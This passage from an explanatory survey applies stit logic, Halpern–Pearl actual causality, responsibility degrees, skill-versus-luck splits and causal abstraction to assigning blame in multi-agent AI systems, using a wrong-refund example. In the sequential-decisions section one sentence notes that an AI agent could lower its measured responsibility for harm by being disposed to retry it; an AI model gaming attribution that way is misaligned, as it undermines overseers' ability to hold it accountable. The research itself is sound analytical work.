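The earlier tests are extreme cases of these two definitions. In the open definition, setting *k* to 1 gives the deliberative stit, and setting *c* to 0 requires that the agent had an option that ruled out the outcome whatever anyone else did. In the fixed definition, setting *c* to 0 gives Sergot's "could have ensured otherwise". Streit concludes that trading counterexamples will never settle which of these tests is right. For instance, *a* is responsible for the vase's ruin under both probabilistic definitions, although that example had seemed to favour Sergot's test.

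Setting *k* to 1 in the fixed definition gives a condition that Streit believes is new: everyone's actions together guaranteed the outcome, but would not have done so if *G* had acted differently. Alice and Bob each meet this condition. But it is logically equivalent to Sergot's NESS condition, because both require that all the agents' actions guaranteed the outcome and that it could have failed with everyone outside *G* acting as they did. Sergot's definition of a contributor therefore already covers Alice and Bob, even though "could have ensured otherwise" does not.

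Streit's definitions also have a weakness, because they set no threshold. An agent that raised the chance of an accident from 1% to 1.1% is responsible if the accident happens, just like one that raised it from 1% to 90%. So is an agent that passed over the safest option, however burdensome that option was. Streit leaves aside how to divide responsibility by degree.

### Attempts and luck

In *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, Broersen (2011) uses probabilities to represent what an agent believes other agents will do. For example, a person may try to open a door without knowing that someone is holding it shut from the other side. The person chooses to try, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on the other agent. Broersen lets nature be one of the other agents, so the same method covers chance.

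Broersen defines an *attempt* at a result as a choice that gives the result the highest available chance, provided at least one other option gives it a lower chance. Buying a lottery ticket is an attempt to win the jackpot, even though the chance is tiny. If any chance between 0 and 1 were enough, every risky choice would be an attempt at both a result and its opposite.

In an example from Broersen (2014), *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, an agent believes that another agent will take one of three options, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One of the first agent's two choices produces the result if the other agent takes either of the two less likely options, so it has a 0.4 chance of success. The alternative produces it only if the other agent takes the 0.3 option. Only the choice with the 0.4 chance is an attempt, although it will probably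 fail.

Broersen uses this framework to analyse *moral luck*, the idea that blame can depend on how things happen to turn out. A man drinks ten beers and drives home carefully, knowing that he is taking a risk. After a kilometre the police stop him and fine him 300 euros. In another version, he hits and kills someone after a kilometre, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. He made the same choice in both. In Broersen's model, he believed he had a 0.4 chance of meeting the police and a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. He was negligent, but he did not attempt either outcome, because he had a more reckless option with a higher chance of both.

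Broersen then defines a moral and a legal prohibition. An agent violates the moral one by making a choice it believes carries at least a certain risk of harm, whether or not the harm happens. It violates the legal one only if the harm happens. The driver is equally wrong morally in both stories, and the difference in punishment is a matter of law. Broersen suggests the law might depend on results for two reasons. Evidence about how much risk someone took is never perfect, so a worse outcome raises the suspicion that the risk was greater. The law also has to regulate a whole society, and fining a drunk driver only 300 euros for killing someone would send the wrong signal to others.

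Broersen concludes that luck in outcomes is always legal luck and never moral luck. The logic doesn't prove this, because the definition of a moral prohibition already attaches the violation to the choice. Someone who believes in moral luck would reject that definition. Broersen also acknowledges Thomas Nagel's argument that denying luck in outcomes only moves the problem to a deeper level, such as luck in a person's character.

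Apart from Broersen's, these tests don't account for an agent's state of mind. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, adds operators for knowledge, intention and obligation to stit logic. These make it possible to distinguish merely causing a result from causing it knowingly, and from causing it both knowingly and intentionally. Each kind of responsibility has an active form, bringing the result about, and a passive form, letting it happen when the agent could have prevented it.

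### The wrong refund

In the refund example, the support agent and the approver have choices, and chance determines whether the record is stale. The simplest model treats the whole run as one moment, before the order tool returns anything. The record is stale or current, the support agent refunds at once or re-queries, and the approver is set to pass or block, which gives eight histories. Every combination is possible, so independence holds. In the run being judged, the record was stale, the support agent refunded at once, and the approver was set to pass.

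Refunding at once leaves four histories open, and the refund is wrong in only one of them. The same is true of passing the refund. The two choices together still leave two histories open, because the record might have been current, and then the refund would have been right. So the agents did not see to the wrong refund, either individually or together.

Each agent could have prevented the wrong refund, however, because re-querying always exposes a stale record and blocking stops any refund. Both are therefore responsible by Sergot's test. Neither needed the other's cooperation, unlike *a* in the vase example, who could guarantee a dry vase only if *b* left it alone. Together, the two agents did see to a 10% risk of a wrong refund.

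| Test | Support agent | Approver | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed the wrong refund | No | No | No |
| Could have ensured otherwise, with the other's action fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not a minimal group |
| Chance of a wrong refund, with the other's action open | 9%, against 0% for re-querying | 8%, against 0% for blocking | 10%, against 0% |
| Chance of a wrong refund, with the other's action fixed | 10%, against 0% for re-querying | 10%, against 0% for blocking | 10%, against 0% |

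Both agents are responsible under both of Streit's definitions. The support agent refunds immediately on 80% of runs, which affects the approver's figure but not the support agent's own, because these tests depend only on the choice an agent made in a run, not the policy behind it.

Sergot's verdict on the support agent depends on a second query never failing. If it missed one stale record in a hundred, re-querying would still have cut the chance of a wrong refund from 10% to 0.1%, but the support agent could no longer have *ensured* that none happened. Only the approver would then be responsible by Sergot's test, while both would still be responsible by Streit's definitions. Streit's approach suits AI agents better because the checks available to them rarely work every time.

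Under Broersen's definition of an attempt, whether the support agent attempts to cause a wrong refund depends, strangely, on which options the modeller lists. The agent has only two options, and refunding at once is more likely to cause a wrong refund, so it counts as an attempt to cause one. If the modeller added a worse option, such as requesting a refund that the agent knows the customer isn't owed, refunding at once would count as negligence instead.

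The distinction between moral and legal luck is more useful. Suppose the shop forbids any choice with more than a 5% risk of a wrong refund, and the support agent knows the probabilities. The agent skips the check in 80 of every 100 runs. On the moral reading it breaks the rule in all 80, but on the legal reading it breaks the rule only in the 7.2 that end in a wrong refund.

The result also depends on which moment the modeller picks. By the time the support agent acts, the tool has already returned the stale record, so the record is stale on every history that remains. At that moment, the support agent's choice to refund at once and the approver's choice to pass the refund together guarantee a wrong refund, so both agents are contributors. Once the support agent has requested the refund, the approver's decision to pass it is enough to guarantee the wrong refund, so the approver sees to it.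 Both agents may have been unaware that the record was stale, but plain stit logic represents only what is still open, not what anyone knows. Broersen considers it an advantage of stit logic that it can treat a drawn-out episode as a single choice. In a run like this one, the modeller's decision about when that choice took place can change the result from nobody seeing to the wrong refund to the approver alone seeing to it.

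The stale record cannot count as a cause under any of these tests, because only agents have choices. An investigator could add the order tool as a third agent, which Sergot's unwitting agency permits, or let nature choose the record, as Broersen does with chance. The three together would then guarantee the wrong refund, but no two of them would, so the tool would be a contributor like the other two. But this treats the tool as if it could have chosen to return a current record, when in the example chance alone determines whether the record is current.

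## Structural causal models: whether a different action would have changed the outcome

In a structural causal model, the stale record can count as a cause, because tool outputs, choices and chance events are all variables. To test a variable, an investigator gives it a different value and works out whether the outcome would have changed.

### Variables, equations and interventions

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, their possible values and equations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the variables into two kinds. *Exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model, and these values make up the *context*. Every *endogenous* variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. No variable can depend on itself, even indirectly, so the equations have exactly one solution in any context.

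The refund needs four endogenous variables. Let *S* be 1 if the record is stale, *A* be 1 if the support agent refunds at once, *P* be 1 if the approver passes the refund, and *R* be 1 if a wrong refund goes out. Otherwise each is 0. The equations are:

$$S = U_S, \qquad A = U_A, \qquad P = U_P, \qquad R = S \times A \times P$$

The exogenous variables $U_S$, $U_A$ and $U_P$ stand for whatever determined what the tool returned and what the two agents did on a particular run. In the run being judged, all three are 1, so *R* is 1.

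An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. For example:

$$(M, u) \models [A \leftarrow 0]\; R = 0$$

This means that in model *M* and context *u*, no wrong refund would have gone out if the support agent had re-queried. The record would still have been stale and the approver still ready to pass a refund. The equations work in only one direction, so setting *A* to 0 changes *R*, but setting *R* to 0, perhaps by stopping the payment at the bank, does not change *A*.

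The *but-for test*, which lawyers use, counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The stale record, the agent's choice and the approver's choice all pass, since changing any one of them to 0 makes *R* 0. The support agent failed the guarantee test in stit logic because the record might have been current and the approver might have blocked the refund. Those possibilities don't matter in the but-for test, because the investigator keeps the record and the approver's decision as they actually were. An engineer can use the test to find that repairing any one of the three would have prevented this refund, but needs other grounds for choosing which to repair.

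### When the but-for test fails

Suppose an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause. If either was enough, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. This is called overdetermination. It would also occur in a shop where either of two approvers can release a refund, if both approved one that should have been refused.

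The test also fails when one cause produces an outcome before another can, which philosophers call *preemption*. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but it doesn't pass the test because the bottle would have broken without it.

Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual cause* in 2001 to deal with such cases, and revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample that Pearl and a co-author, Hopkins, had published in 2003. Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, a set of variables $\vec{X}$ with actual values $\vec{x}$ is a cause of an event φ if it meets three conditions:

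1. $\vec{X}$ had those values, and φ happened.
2. For some alternative values $\vec{x}'$ and some (possibly empty) set of other variables $\vec{W}$, whose actual values are $\vec{w}$, the formula $[\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\; \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$ is true in the model and context.
3. No smaller part of $\vec{X}$ meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is a but-for test in which the investigator may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes this as but-for causation conditional on some suitable further fact.

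To apply this to the bottle, Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits it while it is still intact. Billy's rock did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does. In the forest where either the match or the lightning was enough, the fire still burns if we hold one fixed and remove the other, so we have to remove both to prevent it. The match and the lightning are therefore a cause together, and each is only *part of a cause*.

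The earlier versions let an investigator give the other variables values they never had. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the person survives. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused the survival because it would have made a difference if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, the antidote alone did not cause the survival, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together did.

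What counts as a cause still depends on the choice of variables. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and each throw is part of a cause. In the forest example, the match and the lightning are each part of a cause, but each becomes a cause if the model adds variables for whether the match alone, the lightning alone or both started the fire. Halpern considers this a feature because the variables reflect what the investigator cares about, but he admits he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. Researchers still use the 2015 version, as in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern–Pearl account the most influential, but notes that rival definitions and counterexamples keep appearing and that some philosophers have given up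 looking for a single definition.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns each cause a *degree of responsibility* instead of only classifying it as a cause or not. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch before each remaining vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The paper uses the 2001 definition of causation, but the 2015 definition also gives 1/6 for the 11–0 win, because under it the smallest cause is a set of six votes. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) applies the 2015 definition to teams of agents whose joint plan fails.

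In the refund, each of the three causes has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3, so they can't be shares of the outcome. *AUDITA* (2026) also points out that degrees are not shares when it applies them to failures in systems of autonomous agents. It includes a variable for each action that an agent was required to take but didn't, such as an order to halt that it never sent. This solves the problem of omissions, which token authorship left open. In the refund, *A* = 1 represents both the hasty refund and the missing second query.

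Oddly, a stronger safeguard can raise each approver's degree of responsibility. In the shop where either of two approvers can release the money, each has a degree of only 1/2 if both pass a wrong refund. If the shop requires both to agree, which is safer, each has a degree of 1.

*Blame*, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected from its action, given what it believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the support agent knows the probabilities, its blame for refunding at once is:

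$$0.10 \times 0.90 \times 1 = 0.09$$

The AI system's degree of responsibility would be 1 if the record were stale and the approver passed the refund, and 0 otherwise. If the system believed that records are never stale, its blame would be 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about the side effect, so his blame is 0 relative to what he knew, but high relative to what a doctor should have known. Chockler and Halpern add that moral judgments depend on intentions and on the alternatives available, which their definitions leave out.

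### The jumper and the screamer

Stit logic and structural causal models differ most when one agent's action depends on another's. Sergot shows this with three stories. In the first, someone on top of a tall building may or may not jump, and a sniper can shoot them only if they jump. The fall and the bullet are each fatal. The three possible histories are a jump and a shot, a jump alone, and neither. The person dies in every history that includes a shot, so the sniper's choice to shoot guarantees the death, as the jump does.

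In the second story a harmless onlooker takes the sniper's place. The onlooker may scream if the person jumps, and never screams otherwise. The tree has the same three histories, so by the same test an onlooker who screams sees to the person's death. In the third story the scream comes first and always startles the person into jumping, though they may also jump without it. The tree is again the same, and this time it seems reasonable to hold the screamer responsible.

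The three stories have different equations in a structural causal model. For the harmless onlooker, the scream depends on the jump, and the death depends only on the jump. Setting the scream to 0 changes nothing else, so the scream isn't a cause. In the third story the jump depends on the scream, so the scream is a but-for cause unless the person would have jumped anyway. The sniper's shot appears in the equation for the death. If the bullet killed the person before they reached the ground, the case is like that of Suzy and Billy, and the shot is a cause in a model that records whether the bullet or the fall killed the person.

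Sergot considers repairing the stit test by holding fixed only the actions that don't depend on the agent in question. This gives sensible results. The jumper alone is responsible when the scream depends on the jump, and the jumper and screamer are jointly responsible when the jump depends on the scream. But applying the test requires knowing which actions depend on which, and a stit model doesn't contain that information.

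Another reply is to put the choices in order. If the jump comes first and is certain to be fatal, the death is already inevitable when the onlooker screams, so the onlooker doesn't see to it. But this makes the answer depend too much on the order. If the scream comes first and the jumper always jumps in response, the onlooker sees to the death and the jumper doesn't, because the death is inevitable by the time of the jump. Sergot also notes that there are many ways to build such models, and that people sometimes have good reason to treat successive actions as simultaneous.

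A modeller can also name the actions. Standard stit logic doesn't label choices, so nothing marks one choice as a shot and another as a scream. Sergot thinks these *action types* are essential, but asks whether a logic that included them would still be stit. In *Where Responsibility Takes You*, Canavotto (2020) presents a version, developed with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, that adds action types such as "Alice's shooting" and a relation of *opposing*, which holds when one type of action interferes with another. An action's *expected results* are whatever would follow in every situation like the actual one except that nothing interfered with the action.

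Suppose Alice and Carl shoot at Dan's heart, Diana shoots at his legs, Beth stands petrified, and Dan dies. His death is an expected result of what Alice and Carl did, but not of what Diana or Beth did, so only Alice's and Carl's actions are potential causes. A but-for or NESS test then determines which of them were actual causes.

The drawback is that the modeller has to decide by common sense which actions oppose which. In Canavotto's version the relation also ignores circumstances, so Alice's shooting opposes Dan's skipping rope even if there is a wall between them. All the actions have to happen at once and finish in one step. Canavotto replies that people who build causal models also have to choose their variables and equations, and can then argue openly about which model fits the case. That is fair, but it means that a modeller who uses action types still has to supply the dependencies,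 which is the main burden of causal modelling.

*Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, tries to interpret stit logic in terms of causal models and notes that few people have studied the relationship between them. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, Karimian (2025) instead uses one framework to distinguish whose moves were necessary to bring the outcome about from who had a strategy that could have prevented it, two questions whose answers can differ.

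### Decisions made in sequence

In the refund example, the approver's decision doesn't depend on the support agent's. In longer runs, agents usually react to each other, and holding one agent's reaction fixed while changing another's action can give strange results. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies runs in which several agents act repeatedly, each with only a partial view of the situation. It turns such a process into a structural causal model by putting all the randomness into exogenous noise variables. An agent's action is then a function of some noise and its *information state* (the information it uses to decide). To find out what would have happened after a different action, the paper changes that action, keeps the noise the same and solves the model's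 equations again.

Probabilities alone don't determine whether a different action would have changed the outcome. Suppose an approver passes 90% of requests whether the support agent words them politely or bluntly. It might block the same requests under either wording, or different ones. Causal models of both kinds fit the 90% rate, but under the first, a blunt request that was blocked would also have been blocked if worded politely, while under the second it might have passed. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a class of models that rules out some unintuitive answers, and acknowledge that this choice can significantly affect which actions count as causes.

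They object to the 2015 definition with another poisoning example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold fixed that the wine is poisoned, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death under the definition. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died.

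The but-for test avoids that mistake but can include too much in the cause. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison the victim's water and always uses the second if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance, and the victim dies. Saving the victim would require intervening on both actions, so the but-for cause includes the assassin's *not* poisoning the water at the second chance.

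Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, and divide it according to what each agent knew. An action in the set is part of the cause if its agent would have been in the same information state in the changed run, and only a background condition otherwise. This makes the first poisoning the sole cause in the story with two chances, and the assassin's choice of the wine the sole cause in the story with the bodyguard.

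The difference also appears in simulations of Goofspiel, a card game. Each game had 12 actions, but most games had at least 13 causes under the 2015 definition. In most games, at least four of those causes relied on changing or freezing more actions than necessary, as in the bodyguard story. Correcting such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the calculation method.

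They also found that the degrees perversely assign less responsibility to a more persistent agent. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because an investigator has to hold back the second attempt as well. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this discount by not counting an agent's own background actions. Without this change, an AI agent could reduce its responsibility for a harmful action by being disposed to retry it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be assigned.

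Other work traces how an action produces its effect. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an action's effect that passes through the later responses of a chosen group of agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the total effect into a part that passes through other agents and a part that passes through the environment, then divides the first part among the agents. In the refund example, none of the support agent's effect passes through a change in the approver's decision, because the approver is as likely to approve a hasty refund as a careful one. If the approver were more lenient whenever the support agent claimed to have checked the record, some of the effect of a false claim would pass through the approver. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of language-model agents, treats this research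 as groundwork for finding out why such teams fail.

### Skill and luck

None of these methods divides an outcome into parts that add up to the whole. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) divides up the *return*, the total reward an agent collects in a run, in this way. It begins with an example in which two people each choose numbers for a fair lottery and one wins a million dollars. Their choices were equally good because both had the same expected winnings, so the whole difference is luck.

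Let $V(s)$ be the average return from state *s* if the agent follows its policy, and $Q(s, a)$ the average return if it first takes action *a*. The two parts are:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s), \qquad B(s, a, s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a]$$

The first is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it was than the policy's average choice. This is the skill. The second is how much better the next state $s'$ turned out than expected, and this is the luck. Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as an imaginary agent that chooses the next state, so luck is nature's advantage. The return *G* of any run is then:

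$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \big( A(s_t, a_t) + \gamma B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \big)$$

γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight, and for a short run we can set it to 1. The sum works because each term is a change in the expected return, so the intermediate values cancel out. Pan and Schölkopf used the split to train agents on five simplified Atari games. Accounting for luck improved learning in the games with randomness and made no difference in the others.

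In the refund example, count a wrong refund as a loss of 1, so a positive part means that a step made the expected outcome worse. The expected loss is 0.072 before the run. It rises by 0.648 to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 when the tool returns a stale record, by 0.18 to 0.90 when the agent chooses to refund at once, and by 0.10 to 1 when the approver decides. The approver's decision is also luck from the support agent's point of view, but the same arithmetic can give the approver its own part.

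This calculation uses the fact that the record was stale, which the support agent couldn't see. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the split also works if each value depends only on what the agent has observed and done so far. A stale record looks the same as a current one to the support agent, so the expected loss is still 0.072 when it acts. Refunding at once raises the expected loss to 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the agent's part falls from 0.18 to 0.09 − 0.072 = 0.018. If the approver could see that the agent hadn't re-queried, but not that the record was stale, the approver's part falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The stale record accounts for the rest.

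| Part of the loss | Values based on the true state | Values based on what each agent could see |
|---|---|---|
| Expected before the run | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Stale record | 0.648 | 0.900 |
| Support agent refunds at once | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| Approver passes the refund | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first column is more useful for explaining how this refund went wrong, and the second for judging the agent. In the first, a hasty refund counts 0.18 against the agent if the record is stale and nothing if it is current, although the agent can't tell which it is. In the second, it counts 0.018 against the agent however the run turns out. The second column is close to Broersen's moral reading of a prohibition, under which the violation is the risky choice, not its result.

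The split depends on the order of events, unlike a division by Shapley values. Calculating it also requires knowing or estimating the expected loss at each step. The refund example gives the probabilities, but Pan and Schölkopf had to train a separate model to predict what the environment would do next, which they name as a limitation of their method. Predicting this would be harder for an agent whose environment includes websites and other people.

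Both columns also compare the support agent's action with its own average behaviour. If it refunded at once on every run, an immediate refund would be no worse than its average, and its part would be 0. With values based on the true state, the expected loss before the run would then be 0.09, the stale record would add 0.81 and the approver 0.10. An investigator can also use the values of a different policy in the formula. Under a policy of always re-querying, the expected loss before the run is 0 and the stale record adds nothing, because the second query would have exposed it. The support agent's part is then 0.90. Comparison with the agent's own average suits training, where the aim is to improve on current behaviour, but anyone using the split to assign responsibility must first decide how careful the agent should have been.

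## Causal abstraction: when several parts count as one agent

The calculations so far have treated the support agent and the approver as two agents. But a customer sees a single refund desk, and an engineer sees a model and a harness inside the support agent. Where we draw an agent's boundary affects how much of a result we attribute to it. In the split between skill and luck, with values based on the true state, the support agent's part of the loss was 0.18 and the approver's was 0.10. If we treat both as one desk, its part is 0.28. If the desk also includes the order tool, its part is 0.928, because the stale record then counts as the desk's mistake rather than bad luck. The same problem arises in legal proposals for counting AI agents.

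*Causal abstraction* provides a way to test such boundaries. Researchers compare a detailed causal model with a simpler one that merges or drops some variables, and check whether both predict the same effects from interventions.

### When merging variables is harmless

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) begins with an example in which combining two variables into one failed. Doctors used to think that total cholesterol in the blood affected the risk of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found the opposite. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the risk, so a model that contains only the total can't predict a diet's effect.

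They call a simplification that avoids this problem an *exact transformation*. It needs two maps. The first, τ, turns a state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and the second, ω, does the same for interventions. The condition is:

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

Here $P_L^{\,i}$ gives the probabilities of outcomes in the detailed (low-level) model after intervention *i*, and $P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$ gives those in the simple (high-level) model after the matching intervention. On the left side, the investigator intervenes and then simplifies, and on the right side the order is reversed. For a heated gas, the left side means working out how every particle moves and then calculating the temperature, while the right side means reasoning about temperature from the start. Every intervention in the simple model must also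 match at least one in the detailed model, so that it corresponds to something a person could do.

The condition covers only the interventions that the modeller allows. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a simpler model can replace the individual votes with three group totals. This works if the modeller allows interventions only on the advertisements. If the modeller also allowed an intervention on the third voter's vote, the matching intervention on the group would be unclear.

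Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of ω, can hide important differences between the models. In their stricter definitions, τ determines ω, and the two models must agree in every context instead of only in their overall probabilities. They expect the most useful version to be *constructive abstraction*, in which each variable of the simple model summarises a separate group of detailed variables. In a team of AI agents, no member could then belong to two merged agents at once.

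Few useful simplifications are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which is slightly wrong about every real gas. An approximate abstraction allows the two sides of the condition to differ, and the size of the difference measures the accuracy lost.

### Systems that would adapt to a different world

A valid merger doesn't have to produce an agent. Temperature summarises the motion of a gas's particles accurately, but the gas has no goals. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test for agency, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit passes this test because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock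 that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and on 25% of attempts it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% by choosing left. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time and the mouse learns of this, it will start choosing left.

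To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how that variable depends on others. The mouse's choice on one attempt is an ordinary variable, and the rule it uses to choose is the mechanism. The cheese's location today is also an ordinary variable, and the 90% probability is part of a mechanism. The mouse has a chance to adapt if the probability changes over many attempts, but not if someone moves the cheese once after the mouse has settled on a rule.

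The detection procedure starts by finding which variables affect which. An experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of those two and watches the other, then repeats this for every pair. In the mouse example, this shows that the mouse's rule responds to both how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be.

The experimenter then has to separate the mouse's goal from the means to it. The mouse is responding to a goal if its response continues when the thing it responds to no longer affects anything else, and disappears when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. The response to the cheese meets both conditions, but the response to the ice fails the first, because slipping would no longer matter if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice as a *decision* and getting the cheese as its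 *utility*, the quantity it tries to maximise. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would work as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most policies trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The policy stops changing after training, so the agent is the training process as a whole.

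A language-model agent can also adapt during a run, because it reads text about its situation. Suppose the shop told its support agent that half of all order records had gone out of date. If the agent began to re-query more often, that would be evidence of agency. If it kept re-querying on 20% of runs, as before, the agent's boundary would have to widen to include the developers who would retrain the model or rewrite its harness.

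Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. The procedure can fail when two agents share a utility. In one example, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching the human, and the procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. A support agent and an approver that both tried to prevent wrong refunds could cause the same error.

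*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, criticises that paper's procedure because it finds an agent when a model includes mechanism variables but finds none when essentially the same model leaves them out. It also objects that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, and instead measures goal-directedness by how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. Tom Everitt, one of the shared authors, said in a comment on a forum post by zac_kenton that whether anyone could run the procedure on a real system was "almost irrelevant", since the main purpose of the work was to clarify concepts.

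### The actor–critic puzzle

Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an *actor*, which tries to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, and a *critic*, which tries to predict the reward for each action accurately. Neither part tries to maximise the actual reward. The actor would follow a wrong prediction, and the critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one. Yet the system as a whole pursues reward, and will change the state of the world to get it. An engineer who checked each part's goal separately could miss the system's goal.

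Kenton and colleagues noted that a coarser model of the system contains a single reward-maximising agent, but did not show why that model was a legitimate description. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies that argument by combining mechanism variables with causal abstraction.

Their *mechanised causal models* have two layers. One is an ordinary structural causal model of what happens on a run, with adjustable parameters. The other sets those parameters, which include each agent's policy. Each agent's policy may depend on the other's, so the second layer can contain loops and therefore have several solutions. In a standard example, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. There are three solutions: both choose opera, both choose football, or each chooses their own favourite with a probability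 of two-thirds. These are *Nash equilibria*, where neither person could do better by changing only their own policy.

An agent *responds rationally* to a utility *U* if, in every context *c*, its policy π meets a chosen standard of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use the best response:

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi',\,c}[U]$$

The formula means that no other policy would give a higher expected utility in that context. The context here includes everyone else's policies. This standard alone is too easy to meet. If *U* is the same whatever happens, every policy maximises it, so even a rock would count as responding rationally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that responds rationally and also behaves differently in at least two contexts.

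A *mechanised abstraction* applies the earlier condition to these models. Changing the detailed mechanisms and then simplifying the model must give the same results as changing the simple mechanisms directly. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible setting of the simple mechanisms matches some setting of the detailed ones. A group is a collective agent if a valid simpler model represents it as a single agent.

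For the actor and critic, suppose there are two actions and two states. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action *a* leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's most accurate prediction for action *a* is:

$$Q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

The critic's prediction equals the expected reward, so an actor that chooses the action with the higher prediction also maximises expected reward. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 30% of the time and action 1 does so 90% of the time, while the chance of a reward is 20% in state 0 and 80% in state 1. The critic predicts 0.38 for action 0 and 0.74 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If the rewards are swapped between the states, the predictions become 0.62 and 0.26, and the actor takes action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues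 prove that this holds for all such probabilities, so the single-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction.

But the equivalence holds only while the critic works correctly. The simpler model has no variable for the critic, so an engineer can't use it to work out what would happen if the critic were faulty.

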